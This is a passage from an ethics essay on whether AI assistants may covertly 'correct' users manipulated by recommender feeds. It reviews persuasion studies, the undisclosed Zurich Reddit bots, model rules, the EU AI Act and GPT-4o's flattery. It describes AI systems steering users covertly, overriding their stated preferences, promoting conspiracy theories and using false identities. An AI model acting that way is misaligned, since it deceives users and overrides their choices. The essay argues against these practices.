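|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he wants now (60%) | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 | No | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| What he wanted before the feed (20%) | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 60 | Yes | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 160 | No |
| What he would want without the feed (35%) | 15, 5, 5, 15 | 40 | Yes | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100 | No |

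With the first baseline, the limit forbids the assistant from changing Sam. Switching to either of the others makes a rule meant to restrain AI influence require the assistant to change him, even though the formula and the numbers for B and δ_max stay the same. The last baseline even permits the overshoot, since d measures how far Sam is from 35 percent but not on which side.

None of the baselines is clearly right. The present baseline protects Sam from an assistant that acts on its theories about him, but it also leaves in place whatever the feed has already done. A company could spend two years increasing its users' appetite for politics and then promise not to influence them any further. Using the old baseline would mean treating everything Sam has learned since he joined the feed as damage.

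35 percent seems fairest, because it removes only the feed's effect. But nobody can observe that figure. Randomised experiments estimate a feed's average effect on a group, so the assistant would have to guess Sam's figure from people like him. If the plausible range is 25 to 50 percent, moving him to 20 overshoots by 5 to 30 points. Even a correct figure wouldn't obviously justify moving him to it. It describes the view he would have formed from his friends and the news, and he may have preferred the feed's influence.

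An engineer might try to avoid this history by defining inaction from today onwards and asking what Sam will want if the recommendations stop now. He will drift back to 20 if Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model is right, but stay near 60 if political tastes persist as they seemed to on X. The baseline would then depend on an empirical question that researchers have only begun to answer. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's later model, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), makes the prediction even less certain because, in it, friends who keep using the platform can influence a user who has stopped clicking.

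### What Sam wants to want

Brown offers a way to judge Sam's tastes without choosing among these numbers. On his account, people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection and understand themselves. The first condition, which comes from Frankfurt, depends on Sam's second-order desires (how much politics he wants to want), not on what he watched two years ago.

Brown argues that current feeds are bad at finding out what users want, because they rely on clicks and viewing time. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may like it, hate it, or have looked up to talk to his wife. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Without being paid to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks, because they had been spending more time on their phones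 than they wanted to.

Such users need a way to get the system to act on their wishes, not someone to diagnose them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who chooses deliberately whether to start something but stays with it on impulse. One example is a man who wants calm music while he works but listens longer when the system plays his favourite singer. To teach the system that he wants calm music, he has to keep refusing songs he would enjoy, which is worthwhile only if he looks far enough ahead. Giving him a way to object that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead he has to look.

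If Sam presses such a button, or tells his assistant that he is sick of politics and would like about 30 percent, 30 percent is the target, even though it matches none of the three baselines. The assistant is only helping with a wish Sam already has, as with Ruth when she stays out of dread.

The case is harder if Sam is content. Suppose he says he used to be ignorant, is proud of following public affairs, and is happy with 60 percent. His taste is authentic by Brown's first condition. But the standard objection to Frankfurt applies too, since the feed may also have changed what he wants to want.

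Brown's own examples show feeds doing this. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. Brown also imagines Hao, a married man who has always known he is attracted to men but has never treated it as important. His feed fills with posts for gay and bisexual people, and he forms a new desire to explore that side of himself. Brown regards both cases as gains in self-understanding, which seems right. If so, a second-order desire can be a person's own even though an algorithm helped to produce it.

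A defender of correction will ask why the same isn't true of Bob, who is now glad to be a conspiracy theorist. Brown could answer by comparing what Bob wants to want now with what he wanted to want before, or with what he would have wanted without the feed. But this answer applies the same three baselines to second-order desires.

Brown's condition about self-understanding gives a better answer. His third example is Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. But the feed may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. Her new desire to avoid her relatives depends on a false belief, and explaining why she saw the posts would correct that belief without anyone deciding how religious she ought to be.

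The assistant could treat Sam the same way. It could tell him that the feed suggested political videos because people like him kept watching them, and show him how his viewing had changed. He can ask for less if the change dismays him, but if it doesn't bother him and he still wants 60 percent, his taste has survived the kind of reflection that John Christman's later test requires. The assistant doesn't need to estimate how much he would have wanted without the feed.

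Asking a question still isn't neutral, because its wording can change the answer. For example, people are more likely to prefer a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. An assistant that asks Sam whether he really wants so much politics is already pushing him a little. Explanations may also fail to change habits and fears, and a convinced conspiracy theorist may dismiss an accurate account of his feed as part of the plot.

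Brown recognises that relying on stated wishes has a drawback. House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist, so a system that showed her only what she requested might have kept her from learning something important. Carroll and colleagues found the same danger in serving only a user's initial preferences. Brown proposes that the system point out what a user seems to have in common with others and ask whether she wants more of it. For the contented Sam, the system would mention that people with his history often enjoy something besides politics, then leave him at 60 percent if he isn't interested.

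## What AI systems may do for users they believe were manipulated

If an assistant suggests another subject to Sam but leaves him at 60 percent politics, he can ignore the suggestion. Suppose the assistant then learns from company records that the feed sent him alarming political videos late at night because he found it hardest to stop watching then. Premise 1 now looks plausible, but the assistant still has to decide how to respond. It has at least five options, listed here roughly from the one that leaves the most up to Sam to the one that leaves the least.

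| What the assistant does | In Sam's case | What Sam can still do | Does it need the corrective argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the earlier influence | Tells him why the feed chose those videos | Ignore it, check it or act on it | No |
| Offers controls | Gives him a setting for the share of political news | Choose any share, including 60% | No |
| Argues openly | Tells him why he might be better off with less politics | Answer back or end the conversation | No |
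| Steers covertly | Sends 30% and lets him think he is getting what he asked for | Very little, unless he finds out | Yes |
| Overrides his stated preference | Sends no more than 30%, whatever he asks for | Complain or go elsewhere, if he knows | Yes, unless it has some other reason |

Disclosure, user controls and open argument don't normally wrong anyone, so they don't need prior manipulation to justify them. You may tell a friend how casinos design slot machines whether or not she has ever been manipulated by one. If an assistant wrongly believes that a user was manipulated, the user loses a few minutes. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use, and requires the largest ones to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

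The order of the last two options depends on whether Sam knows what the assistant is doing. If it openly refuses to fetch more political videos, it overrides him, but he can open another app. Covert steering changes less on any one day but is harder to escape, so it may leave him less control than an open refusal.

Deprogrammers often defended force by claiming that argument couldn't persuade converts. An AI developer could make the same claim about Bob, whom a recommender system turned into a conspiracy theorist. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on whether open argument works on people like him.

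### Arguing with conspiracy believers

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's checked claims true and none false.

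The study later needed correcting. In 2026 the journal Science alerted readers to inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public dataset, as Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. That September, Costello and colleagues posted data that included 2,044 believers in the main analyses and showed the same 20 percent reduction. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

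Participants in the 2024 study thought they were talking to a neutral AI system, so the study didn't quite test open argument. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 people that did. The first changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale in the standard version, and by 9.1 points when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out that disclosure reduced the effect by as much as six points.

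The evidence mattered most. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to inform people rather than persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate. In the second experiment, one tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. A message also gives the reader more control than a conversation, because she can put it away and check it the next day.

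Other experiments extend the result. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that AI conversations reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, with the largest reduction among the firmest believers. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a reduction in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs, which are much older. The effect doesn't seem to depend on deference to a machine, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* finds it even when people think the AI is a human. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can also counter theories that are still emerging.

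These results undercut the claim that only covert methods can change the mind of someone like Bob, but they don't show that argument persuades everyone. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, 23 percent of those who started out thinking their theory was probably true ended up thinking it was probably false, so most still leaned towards it. A developer who wanted to steer the rest covertly would have to treat their refusal to change their minds as a sign of manipulation, when some may just have found the arguments weak.

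The results also concern beliefs that facts can contradict. Sam's taste for political news isn't that kind of belief, and he couldn't use evidence about vaccines or moon landings to decide how much of it to read.

### The same method in reverse

A model that can talk people out of conspiracy theories may also be able to persuade people to believe them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against it. The figures below are average changes in belief on a 100-point scale.

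| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, the models were about as good at spreading the theories as at debunking them. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, people rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it, and their trust in AI rose more. So a user's satisfaction with a conversation is weak evidence that it helped him think, just as converts' thanks were weak evidence that a deprogrammer had restored their judgment.

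Asking the model to be accurate cut the promotion effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as strong as before. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them. But even when asked to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief somewhat, apparently by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A company that wants its assistant to correct users honestly therefore can't rely on checking its claims one by one.

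After each conversation in which a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told the participant that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims. This case is rare because the researchers had arranged the manipulation themselves, so premise 1 is certainly true, and had recorded the participant's baseline belief a few minutes earlier. Open correction was enough to reverse the manipulation's effect. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, belief dropped 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below the baseline.

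If the aim was to return people to their earlier opinions, the correction went too far. But it wronged nobody, because participants heard the reasons and could reject them, and a fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. Because the correction came immediately, it can't show how easily people would give up a belief they had held for years.

### When persuasiveness costs accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a reason not to train an assistant to be as good as possible at changing mistaken opinions. In the study, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and the researchers checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

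The most persuasive of eight strategies was to supply many facts and a lot of evidence. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as they could. But their claims became less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the fact-heavy instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later, so some people presumably kept opinions they had formed partly on false information.

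The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. An assistant may therefore lose little persuasiveness by staying accurate. The risk is that a company will judge its assistant by how many minds it changes, because training on that measure rewards making many claims, whether or not they are true.

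An exchange can be one-sided even when the arguments are accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

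Sam can end a conversation like that, but he can't check 294 words of argument before the next 294 arrive. Open argument leaves him more room to decide for himself if the assistant keeps its messages short, gives its sources and doesn't raise the subject again every morning. These limits might make the argument less persuasive, which is acceptable if the aim is for Sam to decide.

### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

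Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

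Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft, the researchers reported that their accounts earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters, and that nobody had said they suspected the comments came from an AI. The comparison wasn't randomised, but the draft suggests that this kind of covert persuasion can go unnoticed even among people who enjoy picking arguments apart.

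The researchers told the forum's moderators only after they had finished, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Many users were furious. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and threatened legal action. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

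The team apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify doing so because malicious groups could use the same methods. This argument is a version of premise 4, with public knowledge as the good end. Nobody claimed that the users had been manipulated beforehand, so the experiment wasn't counter-manipulation.

The reaction is still relevant to covert correction. These users had asked strangers to change their minds and were probably as willing to hear an argument as anyone, but they objected to the false identities and to being experimented on without consent. Sam has asked for political news, not for someone to change his tastes, so he would have a stronger complaint. In the conspiracy theory study, debunking had large effects on volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI, which makes it harder to claim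 that disguise was necessary.

### What the rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as Mowshowitz recalls in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Read literally, this would discourage a model from correcting Bob, even openly, unless a developer had told it to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

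The revision addresses an argument very close to the corrective one. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, for example that he might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its forecast of what he will decide as a decision he has already made. Deprogrammers did this when they acted on their forecast of what a convert would want once she could think clearly.

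OpenAI makes no exception here for users whom someone else has manipulated. In its *Model Spec* (2025), it also promised not to let its models be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that such red lines haven't changed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for restraint that applies to premise 5. If OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging moral questions for all their users.

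In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It allows Claude to influence people through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and to appeal to their emotions or interests only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses, bypass a person's reasoning, or tell even white lies. As a check, Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An assistant that secretly cut Sam's political news would fail that check even if its motive were good.

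Anthropic wants Claude to help people see more truly "by their own lights", which is a corrective aim of a kind. It also asks Claude to consider whether a user would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude. Claude has to predict the user's answer, and a model could misuse that prediction in the way OpenAI warns about. The ban on manipulation limits the damage, because Claude may act on the prediction only by means the user can see.

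The rule for businesses that build products on Claude is worded more loosely. They may not use Claude to manipulate users against their interests, so a business could argue that a corrective trick is allowed because it serves the user's interests. That argument shouldn't succeed, because Claude's own rules on honesty and manipulation apply whatever a business instructs, but the wording shows how easily a qualification about interests could be used to justify corrective manipulation.

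Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and has the force of law. It bans an AI practice when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
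- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A good motive is no defence under the Act, because the effect alone is enough for a violation. The closest thing to a corrective exception is in the Act's introductory recitals, which leave room for lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, if it follows medical standards and the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents. This exception would not have covered what Ted Patrick did to his captives.

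But the last condition leaves a lot of manipulation outside the ban. If the assistant secretly halves Sam's political news, it deceives him, and he may miss a meeting he would have gone to. That probably isn't significant harm, so Article 5 probably doesn't forbid the deception. The ban is more likely to apply to an AI system that covertly turned Ruth against her church and made her lose all her friends.

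A company might also argue that the third condition fails, because the user's decision after the correction is the one he would have made if he had never been manipulated. But the more natural reading compares that decision with the one he would have made if this system had left him alone, still influenced by the original manipulation.

### GPT-4o and its users

All these rules are about influencing a user's choices. OpenAI faced a different problem when some users became attached to GPT-4o, a model with a warm and agreeable manner that it released in May 2024. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days, explaining that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

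On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan "#keep4o", and some described losing a friend. OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technology, and that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

A second dispute began in late September. OpenAI had announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a model better able to handle them. Subscribers who had selected GPT-4o then noticed that a different model was also answering other emotional or personal messages. OpenAI said the switching was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.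 It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which, given ChatGPT's size, could be several hundred thousand people.

The users who protested had various reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found people who depended on the model for their work as well as people who felt a bond with it. Being denied a choice was a major grievance in itself. Anyone who dismisses the protests by saying that a flattering product had manipulated these users into loving it is making the corrective argument. Premise 1 has some support here, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and admitted that one version flattered them, but it had withdrawn that version.

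Even where the flattery did produce the attachment, OpenAI shouldn't decide whether users' feelings are real, because it has had a stake in the answer throughout. It first earned subscriptions from the attachment. Later it had reasons to want the attachment gone, since old models cost money to run and bereaved families had sued it over conversations with GPT-4o.

By analogy, a car dealer who lied about a car's mileage can't demand the car back on the grounds that his lie tricked the buyer into liking it. His wrongdoing gives him duties, such as telling the truth and paying for the damage, but no authority over what the buyer wants.

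The comparison also shows that OpenAI was free to withdraw the model. A dealer doesn't have to service an old model forever, and a company may withdraw a product because it is expensive, unpopular or unsafe. None of these reasons requires claiming that customers' wishes don't count. OpenAI gave such a reason in January, saying that few people still used the model. Users could fairly ask for notice, a way to save their conversations and help moving to something else. They got about two weeks' notice, compared with none in August.

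Rerouting is harder to assess because it applied to users in very different situations. If a user writes that he plans to kill himself tonight, the danger justifies a quick switch to the model most likely to help, whether or not GPT-4o had manipulated him. A widow telling GPT-4o about her husband is in no such danger, and a silent switch ignores her choice of model, which she was paying for. An on-screen notice that another model had answered, and why, would have addressed much of that complaint.

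Altman offered a better standard than attachment. He thought it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly moving away from their longer-term well-being, "however they define it". Under that standard, the widow's fondness for the model is not evidence of a problem. If she says she wants to see her friends more and notices that she is seeing them less, the assistant can raise it with her, and she can decide that her evenings with GPT-4o are worth that.

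### One system and millions of users

Unlike deprogramming, these cases involve no physical force, which makes a correction easier to justify than a kidnapping.

Correction by an AI system could do more harm than deprogramming, mainly because it would reach far more people. The deprogrammer Ted Patrick had claimed more than a hundred deprogrammings by the summer of 1973. If an assistant with 100 million users wrongly concludes that 1 percent of them are victims of manipulation, it will "correct" a million people who didn't need it. Its mistakes will also tend to run in the same direction. Deprogrammers worked for families with different religions and politics, whereas one model applies one idea of a healthy mind to everybody. If that idea is slightly hostile to a movement or faith, millions of people will drift away from that movement or faith at the same time as their friends.

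The motives also differ. Most parents who hired a deprogrammer loved the person they had seized, although they could be badly wrong about what was good for her. A company may care about its users, but it also competes for their time. If an assistant frees Sam from a rival's feed and he then spends the same two hours with the assistant, one commercial influence has replaced another. Being owned by a different company does not satisfy any of Wilkinson's conditions for counter-manipulation. A reasonable test of the company's sincerity is whether its assistant corrects the effects of the company's own products as readily as those of a rival's.

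Outside review may be the most important difference. William Eilers, Jason Scott and Laverne Collins-Macchio knew what had happened to them, so they could call the police and go to court. Judges then examined the deprogrammers' reasons and mostly rejected them. Sam can't complain about a correction he never notices. Unless the company discloses the correction, only the people who judged that he was manipulated review that judgment.

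In principle, an AI system should be easier to inspect than a deprogrammer working in a hotel room. Its developer can log every time it departs from a user's request, publish the rule it followed and let outsiders test it. Regulators or researchers could set up a thousand accounts with different viewing histories, ask for more political news from each, and record what the assistant sends.
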